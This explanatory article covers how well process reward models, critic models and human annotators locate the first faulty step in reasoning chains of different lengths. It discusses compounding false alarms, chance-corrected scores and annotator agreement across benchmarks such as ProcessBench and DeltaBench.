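# How detection of faulty steps changes with length in AI reasoning chains

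## What does it mean to find the first faulty step?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to solve hard problems better when they write out their working. Given an algebra question, a model states a fact, derives others from it step by step, and then gives its answer. This written sequence of steps is called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Since the chain is ordinary text, a second reader can look for the place where it goes wrong. Developers use such readers to train models and to choose among candidate answers, and some researchers want them as one layer of oversight for AI systems. All of these uses depend on the reader finding mistakes. The standard tests of that ability use solutions of roughly five to fifteen steps, but models now write chains many times longer, so it matters how the reader's reliability changes with length.

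### Marking steps as well as answers

The simplest way to train a model on mathematics is to reward it when its final answer is right, which researchers call outcome supervision. A wrong answer after ten steps shows that something failed but not where, and a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

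Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 on grade-school problems and found little difference in final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, knowing the final answer but without a worked solution. Their labels form PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions end in a wrong answer because the team deliberately chose wrong solutions that its current scoring model rated highly. The team then trained a model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied those probabilities to score the whole solution. When this model picked the best of many candidate solutions, it chose a correct one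 on 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of a model trained on final answers alone.

Human labels on that scale are expensive, so much of the later research has been on substitutes. A common method, used for the Math-Shepherd dataset, is to have a model complete a solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other sources of labels, including automatic checkers and the model's own uncertainty. It adds a confidence score computed from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

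A reviewer is the person or model that checks the steps, and there are three kinds. Human reviewers in this research usually have advanced degrees in mathematics or science. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained, like Lightman's, to give each step a correctness score; in its basic form it gives no explanation. A critic is a general language model prompted to read a solution and name the faulty step or steps, and it can reason at length before it answers.

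### A worked example

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most common test for PRMs and critics. One of its problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered in five paragraphs, which ProcessBench numbers from 0 to 4.

| Paragraph | What the solution claims | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes |
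| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No |
| 3 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Yes, taken alone |
| 4 | Therefore n = 28 | No |

The identity in paragraph 2 has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) would have worked, since it turns 208° into 152°, the right answer.

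A critic receives the problem and the five paragraphs, each between tags that carry its number, but not the answer 152. Its task is to check the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none. Here the correct response is 2. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, returned 2 after testing the suspicious identity at θ = 30° and getting √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other. For a PRM, the researchers take the earliest paragraph that the model marks as incorrect, using a threshold on its scores if necessary.

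A reviewer that returned 4 would have noticed a real failure and still got the item wrong. That mistake is easy to make because cos 568° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so anyone who checks the last line with a calculator sees that the solution has failed, two paragraphs after the cause. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats the possible gap between where an inconsistency arises and where it first shows as the central difficulty of the task.

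### Why researchers label only the first error

Paragraph 3 of the cosine solution is a true statement about a wrong number, so careful annotators could disagree about whether to mark it wrong. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because of this ambiguity. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first bad step, but for more practical reasons. Stopping there simplified the comparison with outcome supervision and limited the labelling work, since judging a whole solution without an answer key already means looking for its first mistake.

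In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for looking for the first false step. They labelled 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 very hard physics questions, and recorded the first false step rather than the most damaging one because deciding how much damage a step did is a second and less reliable judgement. The first false step may do little damage. In 24 of the 237 solutions the final answer was right despite a false step, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of those 24. In the other 22, the model had repaired the mistake, left it in an abandoned line of thought, made it in a side remark, or made a numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged.

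Research on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by reasoning, calling software tools and reading the results, often looks for the error that made a task fail. The log of everything an agent does on a task is called its agent record, or trajectory. In a failed record, the critical error is the earliest error without which the task would have succeeded. The agent's first faulty step may be harmless and come fifty steps before the critical error.

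Researchers also differ over what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misapplied concepts, as well as missing conditions or justifications that the solution needs. Yeadon's physicists did not mark a plausible claim as false merely because the solution left out its proof. A skipped derivation could therefore be the first faulty step under ProcessBench's rule but not under Yeadon's.

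The first-error convention suits short chains better than long ones. Newer reasoning models often go back, correct a mistake and continue soundly, so a long chain may contain sound steps after a faulty one. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels every step. It counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation), and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach (error cessation). Conventional training data include a wrong solution's steps only up to the first error, so they give a PRM no examples of recovery.

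### Detection, exact localisation and F1

Detection means correctly saying whether a solution contains an error, while exact localisation means naming the first faulty step. Yeadon and colleagues measured both by asking eight models to check the physics solutions without access to the right answers. On average, the models flagged 62% of the 107 faulty solutions but named the correct step in only 26%. Of all verdicts on faulty solutions, 15% pointed to a step before the real error, 21% pointed to one after it, and 38% named no step. Scoring detection alone would have made the models look more than twice as good at finding errors as they were.

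Neither number means much without a false-alarm rate. A reviewer's catch rate is the probability that it flags a faulty step, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a sound one. The same two rates apply to whole solutions. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions, the highest share among the eight models, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones.

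ProcessBench guards against this by combining two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of faulty solutions for which the reviewer returns exactly the right paragraph, and *b* the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. The score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, scored 7.7% on the faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 100% on the sound ones, because it hardly ever reported an error. The ordinary average of those scores is about 54, but F1 is 2 × 7.7 × 100 / 107.7, or 14.3. A reviewer that scored 60% on both kinds of solution would get an F1 of 60.

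DeltaBench, a benchmark of long chains from He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, calculates F1 differently. The reviewer must find every faulty section of a chain, not only the first. Precision is the share of flagged sections that are faulty, recall is the share of faulty sections that are flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a chain has four faulty sections and the reviewer flags five sections, two of them correctly, precision is 40%, recall is 50%, and F1 is about 44%. Equal F1 scores on the two benchmarks therefore do not indicate equal skill.

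### What ProcessBench contains

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are harder and reach competition and Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions. None was a reasoning model that produces thousands of words before answering. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers and sent each one to at least three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators could not agree. Among solutions with right final answers, the annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

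The researchers also had to decide where one step ends and the next begins. The usual practice is to split a solution at its blank lines, but some models leave one after every equation and others write long blocks. So they removed all the line breaks and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new paragraph breaks between logical steps. They then dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. In their example, a solution about the foci of an ellipse went from about ten short paragraphs to four, with its wording unchanged.

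The resulting solutions are short. Each pair in the table lists the figure for faulty solutions first, then the figure for sound ones.

| Source of problems | Solutions | Average steps | 10 steps or more | 15 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 5.3 / 5.1 | 3.4% / 1.6% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 6.8 / 6.0 | 17.8% / 8.9% | 3.4% / 2.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 8.9 / 8.7 | 33.9% / 27.1% | 9.1% / 8.8% |
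| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 8.6 / 7.4 | 29.2% / 21.6% | 7.5% / 4.1% |

These shares imply that ProcessBench has fewer than 200 solutions of fifteen steps or more. Its results for longer solutions rest on that group, nearly all of which comes from the harder problems. Faulty solutions also run longer than sound ones in every collection, and harder problems generally have longer solutions. Plotting reviewers' scores against length alone would therefore mix the effects of length and difficulty.

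### How long is "long"?

ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps across all four collections. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, report 13.4 steps for their benchmark of 6,216 items, with the first error at step 7.8 on average. Unlike the errors in ProcessBench, these were inserted by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rewrote sound solutions from PRM800K to include particular faults. Inserted faults may not resemble the mistakes models make unprompted, a concern that led Yeadon and colleagues to use only natural errors. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, although a redundant step can be true.

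DeltaBench has the longest chains of the three. Its 1,236 chains come from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and cover programming, science and general reasoning as well as mathematics. They average 4,418 tokens and range from 180 to 13,246. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.) Splitting the chains at blank lines produced too many tiny steps for human annotation to be practical, so He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task. The longest chain has 53 sections. The average chain has 16, close to PRMBench's 13.4 steps, but each section averages about 276 tokens, much longer than a line of algebra.

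Length can thus mean steps, sections or tokens, and the three need not change together. A model that writes more about each sub-task adds tokens without adding sections, and the ellipse solution lost more than half its steps while its words stayed the same. There is also no settled definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) reviews four ways of dividing a chain, from splitting at sentences to asking a model to do it, and reports no consensus. Step length varies even within one dataset. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens in the length of PRM800K's steps. ProcessBench describes its solutions by their number of steps, whereas He and colleagues track performance against tokens. A reader cannot convert a decline from one scale to the other without knowing how much text each step holds.

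## How much accuracy would be lost if every step were checked equally well?

A reviewer that judges step 90 exactly as well as step 3 will still do worse on long solutions than on short ones, because a long solution contains more sound steps for it to flag by mistake. Researchers can calculate this loss from two rates and use it as the baseline for any decline they measure.

### The compounding formula

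A reviewer can judge the steps of a solution in order and report the first one it marks as wrong, as PRMs do on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and a solution with no such step as correct.

Write *s* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *k* for the position of the first faulty step. To name step *k*, the reviewer must accept the *k* − 1 sound steps before it and then flag step *k* itself. It accepts each sound step with probability 1 − *f*, so

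P(exact localisation) = (1 − *f*)^(*k*−1) × *s*

A sound solution of *n* steps passes only if the reviewer accepts all of them:

P(sound solution passes) = (1 − *f*)^*n*

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, round numbers chosen for illustration and not estimated from data. The last column is for a solution with one faulty step and counts a flag on any step as a success.

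| Steps | Names a first fault at this position | Passes a sound solution of this length | Flags a faulty solution of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 67% | 82% | 83% |
| 20 | 54% | 67% | 86% |
| 50 | 30% | 36% | 93% |
| 100 | 11% | 13% | 97% |

The reviewer judges every step equally well, yet its chance of locating the fault exactly and its chance of passing a sound solution both halve every 34 steps. False alarms cause nearly all of this loss. When the fault is at step 50, the reviewer has already stopped at a sound step 63% of the time, and it reaches the fault but misses it only 7% of the time. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase exact localisation at step 50 from 30% to 37%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 49%.

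Detection, by contrast, rises with length because the reviewer is more likely to flag something in a longer solution. A test made up only of faulty solutions would therefore show the reviewer improving. ProcessBench's F1 would reveal the decline because it combines accuracy at locating the fault with accuracy on correct solutions. It would be 78 for ten-step solutions with the fault at step 5 and 18 for hundred-step solutions with the fault at step 50.

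Under the formula, the chance of locating a fault depends on its position, while the chance of passing a sound solution depends on the solution's length. A fault at step 4 is therefore as easy to find in a hundred-step solution as in a five-step one. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the two harder collections. If first errors stay near the start as solutions grow, compounding will mostly show up as false alarms on sound solutions.

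### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the reviewer judges each step only once, that its judgements are independent, and that its two rates are constant. Real reviewers break all of these assumptions, but their results are not always worse than the formula predicts.

Checking errors are often not independent, because false alarms come in bunches. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that uses GPT-5 to check a chain sentence by sentence and flags any sentence that depends on a rejected one. The researchers ran it on 13 DeltaBench chains with 28 to 154 checkable sentences each. In one chain, the tool rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, then flagged 18 sentences in a row. Another run of flags in the same chain lasted 98 sentences. Across all 13 chains, 44% of the false alarms had spread from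 an earlier one.

When false alarms bunch together in a few solutions, the formula underestimates how many sound solutions pass. If 4% of sound hundred-step solutions each contained one burst of 50 false alarms and the rest contained none, the average false-alarm rate would still be 2% per step, but 96% of the solutions would pass, rather than the 13% the formula gives. The gain is smaller for exact localisation, because a reviewer that accepts every step before the fault may be lenient with that solution, and so more likely to accept the fault too.

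Differences between solutions have a similar effect. Suppose the reviewer never raises a false alarm on half of the solutions and has a 4% false alarm rate per step on the other half. At a hundred steps, 51% of sound solutions pass. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the general point that when agents carry out tasks with different constant failure rates, their average success rate falls more slowly than any single failure rate would predict.

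Rates that change along the chain can have the opposite effect. *LUCID* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini's step ratings with the true labels and reports that the model rates too few steps correct, especially among long steps, which tend to come late. Among steps in the last fifth of a chain that only restate something, the share it rated correct was 43.9 percentage points below the true share, so at least 43.9% of those steps were sound but rejected. A false-alarm rate measured on short solutions would then be too low for long ones. If the rate climbed steadily from 2% at step 1 to 4% at step 100, about 5% of sound hundred-step solutions would pass.

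The catch rate can also vary with position. *TrajAudit* (2026) tests an automated system that looks for the earliest decisive error in the records of failed coding agents. The system found 19–26% of the errors in the first fifth of a record and 54–57% of those in the middle. The formula predicts the reverse, since an early fault has fewer steps before it where a false alarm could occur. According to *TrajAudit*, an early mistake in a plan leaves no visible change from correct to incorrect behaviour, and the system often picks the later step where the bad plan first shows. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* describes the same weakness in checkers that go through a chain block by block. They pass a faulty block that looks plausible, then reject a later one that follows from it.

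The formula also changes if the reviewer judges each step more than once. Suppose it reads every step three times, with independent results. If it flags a step when at least one reading judges it faulty, the false-alarm rate rises to 5.9% and localisation at step 50 drops from 30% to 5%. If it flags a step only when at least two readings judge it faulty, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.12%, the catch rate rises to 90%, and localisation at step 50 reaches 85%. Repeated readings by one model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain from voting would be smaller.

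The false-alarm rate *f* also depends on how finely the solution is divided into steps. If a reviewer has a constant false-alarm rate per unit of text, merging steps in pairs raises *f* from 2% to 3.96%, and fifty double steps give the same pass rate as a hundred single ones. Ord makes the same point about agents, noting that under a constant failure rate it makes no difference whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

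### Setting the threshold for a whole solution

A developer can limit the compounding of false alarms by choosing a threshold based on their rate over the whole solution. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) counts a false alarm whenever a successful run crosses the threshold at any step. A successful run is one with a correct final output, though it may still contain a faulty step. In one test, a model scored an agent after each step of answering questions from the HotpotQA collection. A rule that stopped any run whose score fell below 0.4 was meant to hold false alarms to 40%, but it stopped 60% of the successful runs.

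Their remedy uses a few hundred past runs with known outcomes. It takes the most suspicious score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that few of these scores cross it. This doesn't require assuming that scores are independent, because the worst score in a run already reflects any dependence between them. However, it catches fewer failing runs. On HotpotQA, the threshold brought false alarms down to 12%, but the share of failing runs it caught fell from 84% to 36%. A second method, which used a model fitted to the past runs to weigh the whole sequence of scores so far, did much better, catching 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms. The scores therefore held more information than a rule based on one bad step can use.

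### Reviewers that read the whole solution

The formula does not apply to a critic that reads a complete solution and names one step, because the critic gives a single verdict and its false alarms need not multiply with length. It can also reconsider a doubtful step in light of later ones. Its accuracy may still fall on long solutions, which have more text to search and more places that look suspicious, but the decline need not be exponential. A false-alarm rate fitted to such a critic's scores would describe how its accuracy changes with length, not how often it misjudges a step.

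In practice the two kinds of review overlap. ProcessBench's critics receive the whole solution but check it paragraph by paragraph, as in the cosine example. Yeadon and colleagues ran both kinds of review on their physics solutions. They reported the one-step-at-a-time results separately, partly because that procedure flags a solution if it flags any step, so false alarms accumulate.

### Correcting for chance

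Length also affects raw localisation scores in a way unrelated to false alarms. A reviewer that knows a solution is faulty and picks a step at random is right 1/*n* of the time, which is 20% for five steps and 2% for fifty. The same raw score therefore represents more skill on a longer chain.

The usual correction treats the reviewer as if it either knows the answer or guesses. If it knows the answer in a share *K* of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is *L* = *K* + (1 − *K*) × chance. Solving for *K* gives the skill score:

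skill = (*L* − chance) / (1 − chance)

Skill is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect localisation. A reviewer that scores 50% has a skill of (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.375 on five-step solutions and (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.49 on fifty-step ones. If its skill stayed at 0.375, its raw score would drop from 50% to 39% between those lengths. Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of compounding, however. When the fault is at the last step, the formula's accuracy falls from 74% at five steps to 30% at fifty, and its skill falls from 0.67 to 0.28.

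Correcting for chance can reverse the direction of a result. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error in logs from teams of AI agents that had failed at a task. One set of logs had at most ten steps, and the other had 5 to 130. GPT-4o read one step at a time, without the right answer to the task, and stopped at the first mistake it saw. It named the correct step in 15.3% of the short logs and 8.8% of the long ones, while random guesses would have scored 19.1% and 4.2%. Its skill was therefore about −0.05 on the short logs and +0.05 on the long ones, although its raw score nearly halved. The long set is so small that each log changes the score by almost two percentage points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was better on long logs, but it does show that the raw comparison is misleading.

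A reviewer that passes a faulty solution cannot find the faulty step by luck, so Yeadon and colleagues calculate chance accuracy for a reviewer that flags solutions exactly as often as the real one but picks the step at random. They also note that their models flagged early steps more often than late ones, and that a baseline with the same bias would be stricter. The 1/*n* baseline is too low where faults cluster near the start, because always guessing an early step will beat it. The skill score therefore gives too much credit on long solutions with early faults.

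Some studies accept an answer within one or two steps of the right one, which is reasonable when neighbouring steps are both defensible. This tolerance raises chance accuracy most on short solutions. If the fault and the guess are each equally likely to fall on any step, a tolerance of one step raises chance accuracy from 20% to 52% for five steps, but only from 2% to 6% for fifty. A tolerance of two steps raises it to 76% for five steps and 10% for fifty. A tolerance can therefore make a decline with length look steeper than it is. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of their tolerance test for this reason.

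In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), 45–60% of wrong guesses fell within one step of the true first error on a dataset with a median of five steps, and about 25% did on PRM800K solutions with a median of twelve. Chance would produce most of this drop, since a random wrong guess lands next to the error about 40% of the time in a five-step solution and 17% of the time in a twelve-step one. In the physics study, allowing one step either way raised the average localisation score from 26% to 37%, but the chance rate rose by more, from about 8% to 21%, and skill stayed at 0.20.

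### Compounding or worse judgement

After chance is accounted for, accuracy can still decline with length in two ways. In compounding, the catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the reviewer has more steps to get wrong. In per-step decline, the rates get worse because the chain is long, so the reviewer misses more faults or rejects more sound steps. Rates measured on short solutions can predict the loss from compounding at any length, but not the loss from per-step decline.

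A curve of scores against length does not show whether accuracy falls because there are more steps to check or because each step is checked less well. There is a similar dispute over AI agents, whose success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about as well as METR's own curve. He later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves cannot establish this decline, because tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve, and so can tasks whose failure rates rise.

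Zhao proposes running each task more than once. This would help with the imaginary reviewer that has no false alarms on half of the solutions and a 4% rate per step on the rest, which passes 51% of sound hundred-step solutions. If every solution had the same 51% chance, two independent reviews would both pass a solution 26% of the time, but here they both pass it 50% of the time. This extra agreement shows that the solutions differ. Applying the method to METR's data requires assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. For one release, the results suggested that failure rates rise within a task for five leading models, while the result for a later release depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths. An equivalent experiment for a reviewer would put the same faulty step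 into shorter and longer versions of one solution and measure whether the catch rate changes.

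## Do people agree less about the faulty step in longer solutions?

People generally agree less about which step is faulty in longer solutions. Researchers measure this inter-annotator agreement by giving the same solution to several people and counting how often they choose the same step. Agreement matters because most tests score a reviewer by whether it names the step that people labelled as faulty. If those labels become less reliable as solutions grow, a reviewer's score will fall even when its judgement is as good as before. Agreement only measures how consistent the labels are, since two people can choose the same wrong step.

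### Mathematics solutions of five to nine steps

When the first three annotators disagreed about a ProcessBench solution, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, stopping once three agreed. The annotators all had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see a reference solution and answer for every problem.

| Source of problems | Average steps (faulty / sound) | First three agree, faulty | First three agree, sound | Five annotators needed, faulty |
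|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 / 5.1 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 6.8 / 6.0 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 / 8.7 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 / 7.4 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 26.6% |

Annotators agree more on sound solutions partly because "sound" is a single label, whereas those who judge a solution faulty must also choose which step is wrong. Three annotators who all overlook the same error will also agree that the solution is sound.

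The table does not show that length causes the disagreement. Omni-MATH solutions are shorter on average than OlympiadBench solutions, yet annotators agreed on them less often, for both faulty and sound solutions. The researchers provided the reference solutions because annotators reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve the problem. Such doubt depends on the problem and could arise in a solution of any length.

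These percentages also leave out the solutions that annotators disagreed on most. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of solutions, mostly ones on which no three of the five annotators agreed, such as when they split two, two and one. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all solutions.

The 30% discard rate is an average over all four collections. If annotators more often failed to agree on the harder problems, as the table suggests, then agreement falls faster than the table shows. For example, if the researchers had discarded 10% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 40% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones, first-round agreement would have been 60% and 29%, a gap of 31 points instead of 19. The discards also make the benchmark easier than real use, because it leaves out the solutions that experts disagreed on most.

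Disagreement seems to be concentrated in certain solutions. A fourth annotator settled 25.6% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. If each annotator had the same chance of departing from the majority on every solution, and those who departed rarely chose the same wrong step, this would imply a chance of about 18% per person. Only about 9% of the solutions should then have needed a fifth annotator, but 26.6% did. Some faults are therefore obvious to nearly all the experts, while experts disagree about others, and harder collections appear to contain more of the faults they disagree about.

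### Agreeing on the error but not on the step

People agree much more often that a solution is wrong than on where it goes wrong. Before labelling their physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently judged 18 solutions to six questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same step 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

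The annotators argued most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it. The team agreed to count false statements made along the way as errors, but not the decision to abandon an approach. Longer chains from reasoning models often contain more of this trial and error, so annotators have more chances to apply the rule differently. But the pilot is too small to test this, with only six questions, and it doesn't break down results by length.

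For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models produced a separate set of labels for all 237 by debating. When the physicists and the models both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices. With the chance correction used for reviewers' scores, this is a skill of 0.43. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. That author decided 42 of the final labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer and a faulty step.

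Doubtful labels lower the scores of reviewers tested against them. In 19 of the faulty solutions, the physicists and the AI models chose the same step, which was also the final label. The reviewing models found that step 38% of the time, compared with 26% across all the faulty solutions. Some of this difference may be because the 19 errors were more obvious, but some of the reviewing models' choices elsewhere were probably defensible even though they were scored as mistakes.

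When people judge every step, longer solutions also give them more chances to disagree. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators judged each substantive step in about 2,600 answers to multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Their yes-or-no judgements matched at least 95% of the time on every kind of question they were asked. But the disagreements added up across steps, so 22.9% of the answers contained at least one step whose soundness they disputed.

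Agreement about whole chains can fall as chains get longer even if agreement about each step stays the same, because disagreements compound in the way described in the previous section. If two annotators agree on 97% of steps, independently from one step to the next, they will agree on every step of a five-step chain 86% of the time and on every step of a fifty-step chain 22% of the time.

### Agent records of 30 to 156 steps

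The longest material that people have labelled comes from AI agents. Annotators of failed agent records usually look for the critical error, not the first faulty step. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each record in two collections, one of customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and one of coding tasks averaging 120.

They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far three or more annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

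κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa compares observed agreement with chance agreement. Observed agreement is the average share of annotator pairs who give the same label, and chance agreement is the share that would match if everyone picked labels at random in the proportions the whole group used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the critical step, kappa was 0.91 on the customer-service records and 0.67 on the coding records. Observed agreement was almost identical, at 91% and 67%, because two people choosing among dozens of steps rarely match by chance.

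The agreement figure for the coding records is too high. Qi and colleagues had 110 records labelled but dropped the 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. Each remaining record had at least one matching pair out of three, so agreement on those records could not have been below 33%. Including the 24 dropped records lowers pairwise agreement from 67% to about 52%.

Before choosing a step, the annotators also saw the steps that three AI models had proposed, along with details of how the task had failed. The models' proposals matched the final human label in 53–77% of the customer-service records and 31–56% of the coding records. Qi and colleagues point out that no single model determined the labels. Still, good suggestions shown to all three annotators would push them towards the same step, and the suggestions matched the final labels more often on the customer-service records, which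 were shorter. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.67 may come from this help, and some from the difference between customer service and programming.

Agreement can vary with subject matter even when length hardly changes. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts flag bad sentences in AI-written arguments of about ten or eleven sentences each. On surgical questions, at least one doctor flagged 1,077 sentences, and both flagged 598 of them (56%). On the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language with strict rules, both reviewers flagged 78% of the sentences that either flagged. The Lojban arguments had many more flaws. Kappa, which allows for this difference, works out at about 0.56 for surgery and 0.65 for Lojban.

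Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, give a less assisted picture of long records. Their records average 156 steps, and their annotators, who were master's and doctoral students in computer science, had AI-written summaries to help them navigate but no suggestions about where the error lay. The researchers compared 310 pairs of labels:

| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
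|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Most pairs of annotations either matched exactly or were far apart. In the physics pilot, counting adjacent steps as a match raised agreement by 21 percentage points. Here, counting steps within five of each other as a match raised it by only ten. The physicists often seem to have disagreed about which of two adjacent steps was at fault, whereas these annotators often had different explanations of why the task failed.

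One record shows how readers can disagree about which step is faulty. At step 73, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly lodging prices for two-night totals. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the lodging total. Under the benchmark's rule, step 73 is the faulty step because the error began there, but a reader who blames the checks would choose a much later one. Experts settled disagreements by rechecking the original records, and they excluded 60 of 1,200 records in the final review. The researchers warn against treating length alone as a measure of difficulty, because sources differ in how much activity they record as one step.

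The consequences of an error are also difficult to judge. In a smaller exercise, Qi and colleagues had three computer-science students mark every faulty step in 50 failed records and then judge the consequences of each error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step was faulty and 0.38 on whether the agent later repaired the error, kept relying on it, or was unaffected by it. Finding a critical error requires both judgements, and a longer record has more later activity to trace for each candidate.

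Long records also take time to check. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled failure logs from teams of agents, report that their three annotators spent 31, 30 and 23 hours annotating them. Each was uncertain about 15–30% of their labels, and they still disagreed on some when they voted on one another's uncertain cases. Annotators had to open the web pages an agent had visited to judge whether it had missed something.

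### Why agreement is not accuracy

Annotators who receive the same help may agree because of it. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently labelled each of 1,000 agent records, marking every step as correct, neutral or harmful. They could consult official solutions and annotations by three AI models. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 53%, far higher than for picking one step out of a hundred, so this kappa should not be compared directly with those for critical errors.

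Fan and colleagues then had a separate group label 100 of the records again without the AI annotations. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. The team concludes that the AI annotations mainly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias. But removing the annotations would lower agreement whether they had helped people see real errors or led them to repeat the models' mistakes. The 84.1% is also not directly comparable with the 89.1%, which measures agreement between two annotators before discussion rather than between new and final labels. Still, people without the annotations reproduced most of the labels, which limits how much bias the annotations could have introduced.

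Official answers can also mislead annotators. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known public benchmark and judged the official answer to be wrong or unphysical in 16 of them. Annotators who all trusted the same wrong answer would tend to agree with one another even though they were wrong.

Turning agreement into an estimate of accuracy takes a strong assumption. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had judges with experience of elite mathematics competitions mark AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of the 5,062 proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

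0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

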